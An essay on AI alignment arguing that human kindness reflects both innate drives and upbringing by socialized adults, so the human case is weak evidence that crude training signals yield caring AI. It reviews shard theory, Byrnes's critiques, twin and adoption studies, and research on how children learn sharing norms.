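# Upbringing by socialized adults as a confound in the analogy between human and AI value learning

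## The argument from human values and the cause it leaves out

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose aims agree with what people want. Researchers cannot examine systems that do not exist yet, so they rely on comparisons, including one with humans. Babies are born with fairly simple rewards and aversions, and many grow up to help their friends and worry about strangers. Some writers infer that the fairly simple signals developers use to train AI systems might likewise produce AI that cares about people.

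Those babies also had parents and teachers who already held the values in question and spent years passing them on. So two possible causes of human kindness occur together in almost every life. One is innate drives, meaning the rewards and aversions that the genome builds into the brain and that steer learning. The other is the social scaffold, meaning everything that other people and institutions supply to a learner, including examples, correction, reasons, sanctions and protection. Most of the scaffold comes from socialized adults, meaning the caregivers and other adults who already hold and enforce the values a child is to acquire. The outcome to explain is prosociality, which covers helping, sharing with, sparing or cooperating with others, including when doing so leaves one worse off.

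### How brains and language models learn

A brain learns in at least two ways at once. It predicts what its senses will deliver next and adjusts when the prediction fails. It also learns from reward. When something good happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, which makes the person more likely to repeat them. The genome fixes a small set of events that count as good or bad from the start, such as tasting sugar or burning a hand, and the brain learns further rewards by association with these. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives the example of a dog trainer who always makes the same sound before handing over a treat. After a while, the sound works as a reward by itself.

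A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run human-written text through the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue a sermon as easily as a ransom note. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, using both example answers and rewards. The standard reward-based method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that score well.

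Pope thinks humans and AIs learn in much the same way, through a great deal of prediction and a comparatively small amount of reinforcement that directs it. The argument that follows relies heavily on this similarity.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument from human values runs like this.

1. Human innate drives are crude. They respond to things like sugar, pain and smiling faces, and no gene spells out a concern for refugees.
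2. People build their values out of those drives by learning, within one lifetime.
3. Many people end up caring about others, some of them at real cost to themselves.
4. So a learner can come to care about others on the strength of a crude reward signal.
5. AI training resembles human learning, so a crude training signal can produce an AI that cares about people.

In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner published a version called shard theory, which is more careful than the five steps. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) is a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher. Pope and Turner define a value as an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that becomes active in certain contexts. They call such an influence a shard. Suppose a person tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry,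 and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell the joke. After many such episodes, the person has something like a friendship shard, which influences their decisions whenever friends are at stake.

On this account, reward shapes a person's values without being what the person values. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) gives the example of a button that would maximize a person's reward but kill a beloved family member. Most people would refuse to press it because of values they acquired earlier, which in Pope's terms makes them misaligned with their own reward circuitry. Pope adds that this does not imply that aligning an AI is easy.

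The same post explains why the human case matters to shard theorists. Other writers had drawn a pessimistic lesson from evolution, which selected for spreading genes but produced people who use birth control. Pope answers that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through the learning process and reward circuitry, and that someone who knows these and a person's environment learns nothing more about that person's values from evolution. On this view, the way individual people acquire their values is better evidence. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* offers rough weights for predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training: about 60% for human learning, 4% for evolution, and 36% for everything else, including machine learning results. Pope later moved a good deal of that weight to machine learning results.

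Pope and Turner both think that values depend on more than reward circuitry. Pope's formula has three inputs (a learning process, reward circuitry and a training environment), and the matching formula for AI also has three. In the AXRP interview, Pope rejects the blank-slate view and says that, by default, he expects any given trait to be about half genetic and half environmental. He also says that feedback from others helps determine which of their own preferences people come to endorse. In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, describe how adults give children role models to imitate and reward and punish them in ways suited to their innate drives. They add that most people adopt the values of their culture pretty well.

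So shard theory includes the environment. The argument leaves it out between steps 3 and 4 above, where the conclusion attributes the joint outcome of the crude reward signal and the environment to the signal alone.

### Where the confound enters

A confound is a second cause that is nearly always present together with the one being credited, so that the data cannot tell them apart. Suppose that researchers find more lung cancer among coffee drinkers than among other people, in a town where coffee drinkers also tend to smoke. The coffee may be harmless. The researchers can find out by looking at people who drink coffee and don't smoke, but if the town has no such people, surveying more of its residents won't help. (Epidemiologists often use the word more narrowly, for a factor that also influences who gets exposed in the first place. Here it is enough that the two causes travel together.)

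In the argument from human values, innate drives are the proposed cause and upbringing by socialized adults is the confound, just as smoking can confound a link between coffee and disease. Each factor can be present or absent, which gives four kinds of case: both, innate drives alone, upbringing alone, and neither.

| | Upbringing by socialized adults | Little or no such upbringing |
|---|---|---|
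| Usual human innate drives | Almost everyone who has ever lived | Feral children; infants in the worst orphanages |
| Unusual innate drives | Children with callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy, shallow feeling); chimpanzees and wolves in human homes | Chimpanzees in the wild; a program that learns a game from points alone |

Four simple hypotheses could explain why people care about others. If innate drives suffice, people who have them should care whether or not they were raised by socialized adults. If upbringing by socialized adults suffices, people raised that way should care whether or not they have the drives. If both are necessary, only people with both should care, and if either is enough, everyone should care except people with neither. All four hypotheses predict that people with both will care, and almost everyone has both.

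This is why the large number of human beings does very little to separate the effects of drives from those of upbringing. Pope prefers human learning to evolution as evidence partly because humanity evolved only once, whereas there are billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and history, and each a separate data point. That is a fair reply to the argument from evolution. But suppose that the hypothesis that drives suffice and the hypothesis that drives and upbringing are both needed give the same probability p that an ordinary child in an ordinary home comes to care about others. Observing one such child multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by p/p, which is 1, and observing a billion more still leaves the odds unchanged. Ordinary homes do vary in how strict or devout they are, but in nearly all of them somebody objects when one child hurts another.

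The same gap affects evidence that Pope finds especially telling. Pope points out in the AXRP interview that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, although their sensory input differs greatly and evolution can hardly have prepared the brain for blindness. People who have lived with a single brain hemisphere since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else. Pope concludes that human values are robust to large changes in the learner and in the data. They do seem robust to those particular changes. But blind children also have parents, and hear the same praise and scolding as their sighted siblings, so the comparison varies sensory input without varying upbringing.

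Readers noticed the problem early. Joachim Bartosik, commenting on Pope's 2022 post, wrote that people learn their values from an environment shaped by earlier people and inhabited by present ones, so "observing that humans learned human values doesn't tell us anything." That goes too far, because children might have proved unteachable. Belrose replied that human learning does have a target of its own, roughly the things that helped ancestral humans leave descendants, including cooperation, and that people hit this target fairly well. Belrose thus credits innate factors again, but doesn't show that they could have produced this result without other people.

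Pope's later writing makes the omission easier to see. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains that in a typical animal species, each generation learns throughout its life, and everything it learned is lost when it dies. Humans, however, pass on much of what they learn. A human child's "training environment" therefore includes what earlier generations worked out about how to live together, but a formula that lists environment as one of three inputs doesn't show how much that environment contains.

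Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made the point most directly in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Byrnes argues that Pope and Belrose mix two stories about children. In one, people have evolved drives that make them want to be prosocial, fit into their culture and imitate role models. In the other, parents and society gradually shape children into kind and productive adults through rewards, punishments and control over what they experience. Byrnes strongly favours the first story. To Byrnes, the idea that adults make children kind sounds almost as absurd as the idea that they give a child's heart its four chambers. But one can agree that Pope and Belrose mix the two stories and still favour the second, or suspect that both describe parts of a single process. A drive to win approval, for instance, pulls a child towards whatever the people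 nearby approve of, so its results depend on who those people are.

The confound doesn't refute the argument, since innate drives may still turn out to be the main cause of human values. But the confound means we can't infer this from the top left cell, so the evidence has to come from the other three.

### Necessary, sufficient, or more important

People who say that upbringing is what makes humans good may mean any of three things, each with different consequences for AI.

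They may mean that upbringing is necessary, so that a child with ordinary drives but no socialized adults would not come to care about others, or would do so only in some stunted way. If so, step 4 of the argument is false as it stands, because the crude signal is not enough on its own. Anyone who wants an AI to learn to care as humans do would have to supply a similar upbringing or a substitute for it, though this leaves open how hard that would be. How much upbringing is necessary also matters. Byrnes accepts that parents can ruin a child by isolating it from all human contact, but thinks that they do little to shape its character within the normal range. On that view, a child needs some minimum of human company, which most children get, and its character otherwise depends mostly on its disposition.

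Or they may mean that upbringing is sufficient, either for human children or for any capable learner. Only the second claim would justify the plan of simply raising an AI in a loving family. Byrnes rejects that plan in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised 2026). People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm rules, and some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries. Byrnes also quotes an old essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, which says that "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers." Yudkowsky argued that a child's kindness is a conditional response to kind treatment, and that both the condition and the response are part of the child's design, so kind treatment would do nothing for a machine without that design.

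Pope doesn't hold the ambitious version either. A commenter on Pope's 2022 post imagined a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society and takes chemistry class. Pope agreed that it would probably learn to value very different things from a human with the same experiences, since it would lack human reward circuitry. The commenter replied that, in that case, the human evidence comes entirely from learners who were human to begin with. This is the same confound, because human drives and a human upbringing seldom occur without each other.

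The remaining possibility is that upbringing explains more than innate drives do. Unlike the other two claims, this one is about how much of the difference among members of a population goes with each cause. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but it explains almost nothing about which houses in a city burn down, because every house has it. Similarly, upbringing could be necessary for kindness yet account for very little of the difference between ordinary adults, or it could be unnecessary yet account for much of that difference. Pope's half-and-half expectation is a claim about such differences, so it leaves open whether a human child could do without either half.

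The comparison with AI is also complicated because people draw the line between nature and nurture in different places. Scott Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* imagines an AI that goes through something like a human childhood, and argues that nurture will matter more than nature once the AI is capable enough. It counts transistors, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) and the network's architecture as nature, and the training data and training procedure as nurture. But the training procedure includes whatever turns events into rewards, and in humans that is the reward circuitry, which is innate. So even if Viteri is right about AI, it doesn't follow that upbringing outweighs innate drives in people. One commenter on the post made the related point that an environment isn't training data until someone specifies how situations become rewards or losses. The commenter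 added that no outside force obliges children to learn to play well with others, and that most children have an internal desire to do so.

### What the confound means for AI

Every AI system belongs in the bottom row of the table, because none has innate human drives. The argument from human values therefore uses a case in the top left cell to draw a conclusion about one in the bottom row. The remaining dispute is over which column AI training belongs in.

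An optimist could reply that a language model has read more human advice, argument, apology and reproach than any child could hear in a lifetime. It also takes this material in more directly than a child does. As Byrnes observes, people imitate one another because they want to, whereas a pretrained model produces human-like text without any wish to imitate, because it is trained to predict such text. If human values come mostly from upbringing by socialized adults, and if text can serve the same function, then it hardly matters that nobody has written down the innate drives. Belrose made a similar argument in the comments on Pope's post, writing that concern for the far future took thousands of years of cultural development to emerge, and that developers can pass it on by training AI to imitate the human thinking that leads to it.

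But arguing this way changes the original argument without acknowledging it. That argument began with a crude signal that stands in for innate drives. RLHF doesn't fit that description, because the people who compare the outputs are socialized adults and, as Byrnes insists, the reward model approximates their adult preferences. Byrnes gives the example of laughter. The innate drive behind it is probably some odd combination of hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and bears little resemblance to the adult sense of humour that human raters would use. On this view, RLHF corresponds to the caregivers in the analogy. That may be good news, and Byrnes says that a direct argument for RLHF as a way of capturing adult preferences might well be convincing. But that argument would need evidence about text and feedback, and the observation that crude drives turn into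 kind people would no longer support it.

A pessimist can argue that AI lacks a human upbringing, since reading about a scolding isn't the same as getting one, and a model in pretraining has no caregivers to depend on and no playmates to lose. Byrnes also worries about systems that developers may build later, and expects the most powerful AI to learn more as brains do, through continual reinforcement, and to rely much less on predicting human text. Such a system would need both the right social instincts and the right life experience, which *Two paths forward* says would together yield an AI with prosocial goals. Byrnes guesses that the instincts might take only a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are, and there is no particular reason to expect a crude signal that developers picked for convenience to resemble them. Byrnes's *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse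 seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* accordingly argues that the decent behaviour of most people should stop reassuring us once we notice that it depends on special conditions, chiefly an innate reward that Byrnes calls Approval Reward.

The pessimist's case therefore holds if an AI lacks either the drives or the scaffold, unless the optimist can offer a working substitute for whatever is missing or a reason to think it was never needed. Pope offers a principle for this situation in the AXRP interview, comparing alignment to copying a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph reproduces the colours exactly but misses the texture of the paint, while a second painting gets the colours slightly wrong but may reproduce features that nobody thought to list. On this principle, when people can't say exactly what their values consist of, it is safest to repeat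 the process that produced them.

Taken literally, the principle supports including upbringing, which is as much a part of that process as the reward circuitry. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked roughly why shard theorists did not work on reproducing human childhoods. Pope answered that current training already resembles the brain's learning quite closely, that most of the remaining differences probably don't matter, and that a few of them are better left alone. For example, people can overturn their whole moral outlook in private, and Pope would rather not build that into a machine. He covers the learning algorithm well enough but says much less about the parents.

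## Why twin and adoption studies do not settle the question

Psychologists study twins and adopted children to separate the effects of genes from those of the home. At first sight, the results suggest that upbringing matters little. Among adults in rich countries, people who grew up in the same household are hardly more alike in personality than expected from their genes alone, and several studies find much the same for kindness in children. If upbringing had little effect on whether people care about others, innate drives would explain most of that care, and the confound would be harmless.

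### How the twin design works

Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together with the same parents. So if identical twins are more alike in helpfulness than fraternal twins, the extra likeness presumably comes from the extra shared genes.

Researchers measure the trait in many pairs of twins and calculate one correlation for identical twins (rMZ, for monozygotic) and one for fraternal twins (rDZ, for dizygotic). A correlation of 0 means twins are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means they match perfectly. The researchers then divide the variance, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, into three parts. A is the part associated with genetic differences. C is the part due to the shared environment, which is everything apart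 from genes that makes children in the same home more alike. E is the remainder, which includes illnesses and friendships that only one twin has, luck, and measurement error.

Identical twins share all of A and all of C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C. With the total variance set to 1, this gives three equations:

- rMZ = A + C
- rDZ = ½A + C
- A + C + E = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half of A, and the rest follows:

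- Genetic share: A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- Shared-environment share: C = 2rDZ − rMZ
- Remainder: E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that rMZ is 0.50 and rDZ is 0.25. The genetic share is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.25), or 50%, the shared environment's share is 0.50 − 0.50, or 0%, and the remainder is 50%. If rDZ were 0.40 instead, the genetic share would be 20% and the shared environment's share would be 30%.

The formulas depend on several assumptions, which Byrnes discusses in *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025). If parents treat identical twins more alike because they know the twins are identical, A comes out too high. If people tend to marry genetically similar partners, C comes out too high. Genes that work only in combination push C down, sometimes below zero, because fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes.

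Byrnes therefore trusts adoption studies more for estimates of C. Adoptive siblings share a home but are no more related than strangers, so any likeness between them suggests an effect of the home. These studies also have a weakness, because agencies don't place babies at random.

### Estimates for prosociality and values

The largest study of children's prosociality in this literature followed 9,424 British twin pairs, whose parents rated them at several ages. Hur and Rushton report in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (2007) that the genetic share of the variation in that study rose from 32% at age two to 61% at age seven, while the share from shared environment fell from 47% to 3%. Their own study covered 514 South Korean twin pairs aged two to nine, whose mothers rated each child on five items about sharing, helping and being kind.

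Other researchers have asked children about their values directly. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, gave questionnaires to 399 German twin pairs aged seven to eleven and to their parents. The questionnaires covered values including benevolence, meaning care for the people around oneself. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, had 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins sort 20 cartoons by how important the pictured goals were to them. Some cartoons showed self-transcendence, the researchers' term for concern with the welfare of others.

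| Study | Measure | Genetic | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British twins, age 2 | Parents' ratings of prosociality | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| British twins, age 7 | Parents' ratings of prosociality | 61% | 3% | 36% |
| Hur and Rushton, ages 2–9 | Mothers' ratings of prosociality | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Kandler and colleagues, ages 7–11 | Children's own ratings of benevolence | 40% | 1% | 57% |
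| Uzefovsky and colleagues, age 7 | Children's own ranking of self-transcendence | 29% | 0% | 71% |

(The German row adds up to 98% because the model assigned another 2% to an overlap, in which parents pass on both genes and a home that suits those genes.)

Hur and Rushton cite studies in which genes account for about 50% of the variation among adults in altruism, empathy and social responsibility. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found significant genetic effects, accounting for 24.5% to 85.7% of the variation, and generally weaker effects of the shared environment.

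The zeros in the table are less exact than they look. Hur and Rushton's full model put the shared environment at 17%, but they dropped that term because the model fitted almost as well without it. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect such an effect. Among the seven- to nine-year-olds, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.03, which under the simple formulas give a genetic share of 120% and a shared environment of −57%. These impossible figures suggest either that genes work in combination or that 94 pairs are too few.

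The results also depend heavily on the method of measurement. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* reports that genes accounted for 60–69% of the variation in parents' reports at age seven, but that an experiment giving children aged seven to nine a chance to compensate someone found no significant influence of genes or the shared environment. Parents report a general impression across many situations, whereas the experiment recorded behaviour in one.

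Still, the studies agree fairly well that the shared environment explains little of the variation by middle childhood, at least for kindness. It can matter more for other values. Uzefovsky and colleagues found no genetic influence on openness to change, while the shared environment explained 19% of the variation. They also cite a study of religious values in which the shared environment explained 44% of the variation in adolescence and still explained 37% in young adulthood.

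### Miller's objection to shard theory

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, used findings like these to argue against shard theory. He read Pope and Turner as near blank-slate theorists, who hold that everyone starts with the same few crude rewards and learns the rest. If that were right, he argued, adults' values should differ mostly because their experiences differ, including their experience of family. But twin studies find genetic influence on moral intuitions, political views, religiosity and much else. Miller also cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, which attributed an average of 49% of the variation in a trait to genes. Collins, in *Fifty years of twin studies*, likewise takes that meta-analysis to show that genes have a strong influence and the family a weak one.

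Miller argues that if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then took over, the genetic share of differences between people should shrink as children grow up. For several traits it grows instead, as it did in the British twins.

Pope and Turner replied that they had never assumed identical reward circuitry. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selecting the friendliest animals in each generation. This would not have worked unless the foxes' innate rewards differed, and Pope expects people's innate rewards to differ too. Shard theory is about how genes can influence values. Pope and Turner doubt that the genome can pick out a learned concept, such as death, because each person's brain stores it in a slightly different place. But genes can still change what a person finds rewarding, and the person then learns different values. Turner had earlier made a similar point about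 mathematical ability, which is heritable although nobody supposes that evolution encoded algebra in the genome.

On age, Pope pointed out that the reward system keeps working throughout life. A new reinforcement learning program acts at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function as training goes on. Byrnes made the same argument using a person as the example. Someone whose innate rewards incline them towards authoritarian ideas won't hold such ideas during a sheltered childhood in which nobody mentions them, but by adulthood they will probably have heard the arguments and found them appealing.

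This reply seems right to me as far as heritability goes: learned values can be heritable.

 It leaves the confound untouched, however, because nearly all the people in the evidence on both sides had socialized adults around them.

### Byrnes on ordinary homes

Byrnes's rule of thumb that parents do little to shape a child's adult character rests on twin and adoption studies. Adoptive siblings grow up with similar screen-time limits, similar schools and the same parental tempers, yet as adults they are not much more alike than two random people. Biological siblings who grow up apart end up about as similar as those who grow up together. Knowing whether the adoptive parents divorced therefore does little to help predict whether an adopted child will become an anxious adult.

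Byrnes explains this by describing children as active agents who choose whom to admire and copy, and who often prefer older children to their parents. Children also experiment, so by adulthood everybody has tried being dishonest or vain, and has kept doing it if they found it appealing on balance. Parents have more influence over options a child might never think of unaided, such as an obscure hobby or living in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana.

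This account counts against parents as the main source of differences in character, but it leaves most of the social scaffold in place. Most of the older children a child admires were themselves brought up by adults. The appeal of dishonesty also depends partly on how other people react to it, and in almost any home or school, someone will eventually object to a child who lies a lot.

Byrnes attaches several caveats to the rule. Some adult outcomes, such as religious affiliation, political party and going to college, depend heavily on the shared environment. Small effects can still matter, for instance if better parenting makes a struggling boy more likely to hold down a job later. A happy childhood is also good in itself.

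The main caveat is that the rule covers only reasonably common, middle-class ways of raising children. Byrnes points out that something that happens to almost everyone in a population, or to almost no one, can have a large effect while C stays near zero. Byrnes's examples include extreme neglect, grinding poverty and parenting skills that hardly any parent has.

### Differences and levels

Twin studies estimate what causes differences between people, so they cannot detect a cause that everyone shares, even if the trait depends on it. High heritability also does not fix a trait's average level. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021) notes that height is strongly heritable, yet the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War.

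The same reasoning applies to upbringing, and a hypothetical example shows how much a twin study could miss. Suppose that 1% of children lack the social scaffold, and that this makes them two standard deviations less prosocial than they would otherwise be. That effect is large enough to move an average child below about 98% of other children. When a fraction p of a population differs from the rest by d standard deviations on average, the difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. Here that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 4, or about 0.04. If the variance from all other causes is 1, the missing scaffold accounts for under 4% of the total.

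The result changes with the number of children affected, even though the harm to each affected child stays the same:

| Children without the scaffold | Variance added | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, no child is raised by socialized adults and the average has dropped by two standard deviations, but a twin study would still estimate the contribution of such an upbringing at zero.

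Real samples are probably close to the first row. Kandler and colleagues contacted families by phone or mail and needed the parents' consent. They classed 90% of the families as middle or upper middle class and the rest as lower middle class. Hur and Rushton interviewed mothers by telephone, so every child in their study had a mother who could say how often the child shared things. Children without a parent to give consent or answer questions could hardly have entered either study.

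These studies also don't detect the effect of a nation's shared culture, for the same reason. All the children in the Korean study lived with Korean laws, schools and manners, so none of these could explain why one child was kinder than another. One of Miller's readers objected that culture shifts average values, while twin studies look at differences within a culture. Byrnes cites the rapid change in attitudes to gay people as evidence that parents don't simply instil their own values in their children. But the change also shows that a population's values can shift a long way in too short a time for its genes to have changed much.

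A low estimate of C, the shared-environment component, does limit what a defender of upbringing can claim. If upbringing is indispensable, the indispensable part must be something that nearly all homes and their surroundings provide, since the differences between ordinary homes seem to matter little. That would be encouraging for anyone trying to give an AI system a substitute for upbringing, because the details might not have to be exactly right, but it gives no reason to think the system could do without a substitute.

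### The same caution about the genetic share

The genetic share, A, also leaves out whatever everyone has in common. If every baby were born with an equally strong dislike of other people's crying, that drive could be essential to human kindness and still add nothing to A. A genetic share of 50% therefore does not mean that innate drives account for half of what makes people kind.

Some of those genetic differences may even take effect through upbringing. Byrnes repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a society that despises red-haired children, whose families and schools neglect them. If those children then do badly on intelligence tests, genes for red hair will look like genes for low intelligence. In the same way, an easygoing toddler may get more patience from adults and learn more kindness from them, and a twin study would rightly count the result as genetic. Cultural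 transmission can also look like genetic inheritance. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on a cultural trait in the same proportions as they pass on genes, researchers cannot separate the two without data on families split up by adoption or fostering.

A finding that genes explain 50% of the variance and shared environment almost none can fit both the hypothesis that innate drives are enough to produce kindness and the hypothesis that kindness also requires upbringing by socialized adults. Children who grew up in the worst institutions offer a better test, because they had the innate drives but very little of that upbringing.

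## How children take on the values of the people around them

Observations of children and experiments with them show some of what twin studies miss. Researchers who do this work have a fairly detailed picture of what other people contribute to a child's values, but they agree less about what in the child responds.

Much of this research concerns social norms. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in defining a social norm as a rule that people follow when they believe that enough others in their community follow it and that enough others expect them to. A norm becomes something like a value, in shard theory's sense, once it influences what a person does when nobody is there to enforce it.

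### From watching others to following a rule alone

Children are choosy about whom they learn from. In one experiment, German 14-month-olds copied speakers of their own language more readily than speakers of a foreign one (cited in Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026, *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*). Many researchers also think children prefer to learn from older and more prestigious people and tend to adopt what most people around them do, although Heyes (2023) notes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that critics dispute that children favour the majority.

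At first a child copies particular acts. Among the BaYaka, foragers in the Republic of the Congo, children say that their mothers taught them to share by showing them how to divide the evening meal. Women then send the children to deliver the plates. In play, a child may carefully hand out tiny portions of food to other children, much as the adults do.

Children infer rules from acts like these, sometimes very quickly. Three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object "correctly" just once will protest when someone uses it differently. The number of people they watch also matters. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Nelson Darling and Blake, 2025) reports that children aged four to eight gave more away after watching two or three people give, but not after watching one person give several times. The children therefore seem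 to have taken agreement between people as a sign of a rule, rather than just imitating what they saw.

Other people then correct the child. San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-olds who hand objects over. When Aka children in Central Africa refuse to share, caregivers may withhold food, gossip about them, insult them or hit them. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which young children helped more when an adult explicitly encouraged and guided them, and went on helping more afterwards. Methods vary between cultures. German mothers ask, plead and explain, while Brazilian mothers make serious and insistent requests, and in each country the local method is associated with more helping by toddlers. Children soon enforce rules themselves. Heyes cites a finding that six-year-olds will accept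 a loss themselves to punish someone who divides things unequally between two other people.

Some adults also give reasons, which differ from place to place. BaYaka adults blame improper sharing for failed hunts and say that stinginess angers the forest. Teachers in some Chinese schools compare pupils with their classmates and add moral comments. But children will follow a rule without hearing any reason for it. In an American experiment that Schroeder and colleagues describe, four- to nine-year-olds gave away more candy after hearing a generous figure than after hearing a selfish one. The effect was the same whether the experimenter said they should give that amount or that most children do. Reasons may matter more when a child has to apply a rule to a case nobody has mentioned, which this experiment didn't test.

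Children seem to find rules hardest to follow when nobody is watching. From about age five, they are more likely to be selfish when nobody can see them. They may also know a rule long before they want to follow it. German children aged six to nine shared more when researchers told them to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished.

Adults do follow some norms without an audience. Heyes gives the example of tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again, and in laboratory games people give money to anonymous strangers they will never meet again. But a player who is anonymous to the other players may still be observed by someone else. In the sharing game that House and colleagues used, the recipient was absent and never learned who the child was, but an experimenter laid out the tokens before each choice, so children could still have shared to please an adult.

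### Caregivers, peers and institutions

Caregivers usually have the first chance to teach a child to share, but children soon learn from other people too. Lew-Levy and colleagues interviewed 66 adults in two villages where BaYaka live alongside Bandongo, who fish and farm, and asked from whom they had learned to share. People in both groups named several sources, including parents and peers. Most Bandongo said someone had instructed them, whereas most BaYaka said they had watched and imitated others. The researchers suggest that the difference may reflect how complicated each group's norms are. BaYaka share most things unconditionally, while Bandongo have specific obligations to elders and in-laws and keep track of debts.

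The same team expected children to learn norms for sharing within their own group earlier than norms for sharing with the other group. But in a sharing game with children and adults, both kinds of norm appeared in middle childhood. Where children regularly see adults cooperate with outsiders, they seem to learn to do so at the usual age.

Peers teach children a lot, in some places more than adults do. Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, cite research on forager children, who learn from other children how to find much of their own food and get more teaching from them than from adults. Peers can also make a child less generous. *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* describes a game in which participants divided ten points with a stranger, saw that a peer had given away either nothing or half, and then divided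 ten more. Participants moved towards the peer's example, and this influence weakened during adolescence.

Children also learn norms through institutions, which influence who their peers are. In the Congolese villages, a crier walks through both neighbourhoods in the evening with the day's news and reminders to cooperate, and children attend the council meetings that settle disputes. BaYaka adults act out selfish behaviour in satirical performances. Matsigenka children in Peru took on norms of their Mestizo neighbours, mainly through contact at school. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that randomly assigned children to preschool and found that those who attended had more egalitarian preferences in middle childhood.

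The influence of each source is hard to separate because the sources overlap so much. A child's friends have parents of their own, the parents may sit on the village council, and the teacher may be a classmate's aunt.

### Rival accounts of what drives the process

Some researchers argue that children absorb norms because humans evolved a mechanism for it. Others argue that children do so because people teach them to think in terms of rules, and still others that children do so because they want to be liked.

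Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed that humans have an evolved norm psychology, a set of abilities and motives for detecting, following and enforcing social rules. Heyes takes the clearest version of the idea from the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. In their model, one innate mechanism detects signs that a norm exists, works out its content and passes this to a second mechanism, which stores the rule and produces motives to obey it and to punish anyone who doesn't. Children learn the rules, but the mechanisms are inborn. Supporters point out that every known culture has norms, that normative behaviour appears early and without much obvious teaching, and that people often comply when they have nothing to gain.

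Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, summarize the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of how cooperation gave rise to norms. In his account, human ancestors came to depend on hunting and scavenging large animals in pairs or small groups about 400,000 years ago, which favoured individuals who could form joint goals and who treated their partners fairly. Later, as groups grew and competed, doing things the way one's own group did them became important, and conventions and norms followed. On this theory, children are born ready to share goals and attention with others, and to see a rule as what "we" do.

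Sauciuc and Persson object that the theory treats abilities that appear early in childhood as universal and largely unaffected by culture, and that most of the evidence comes from Western children. For example, infants in some cultures show little of the shared pleasure that is supposed to mark true joint attention, in which two people attend to something together.

Heyes agrees that norms are vital to human cooperation but doubts that people genetically inherit a mechanism dedicated to them. She thinks norms depend partly on implicit processes, which are genetically inherited but are general-purpose forms of learning shared with many other species. They also depend on explicit processes that are specific to norms. Children build these out of reasoning and an understanding of other minds, by interacting with people who already have them. Heyes calls such a culturally inherited skill a cognitive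 gadget. If she is right, the people around a child supply both the rules and much of the ability to understand a rule, comment on it and hold others to it. Heyes presents this as a framework that still needs testing.

Byrnes emphasizes motivation. He thinks that innate drives make children want to absorb their culture, and that the most important of these is a wish to be liked by people they admire. His explanation doesn't require a mental mechanism specifically for norms, and Heyes could agree with him on this. The wish to be liked could also explain why people follow rules when alone, since they can imagine how someone they admire would react.

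In principle, these accounts make different predictions. If norm psychology is innate, children should be able to spot and enforce rules even when they have had little chance to learn how, and they should do so at similar ages however much the adults around them talk about rules. If Heyes is right, children who have had few conversations about rules should be slow to enforce and discuss them, even if they are otherwise bright. If Byrnes is right, children who see two people equally often but admire only one should take on that person's values and mostly ignore the other's. His account also predicts that a child with an unusually weak wish for approval will learn the rules but not care much about them.

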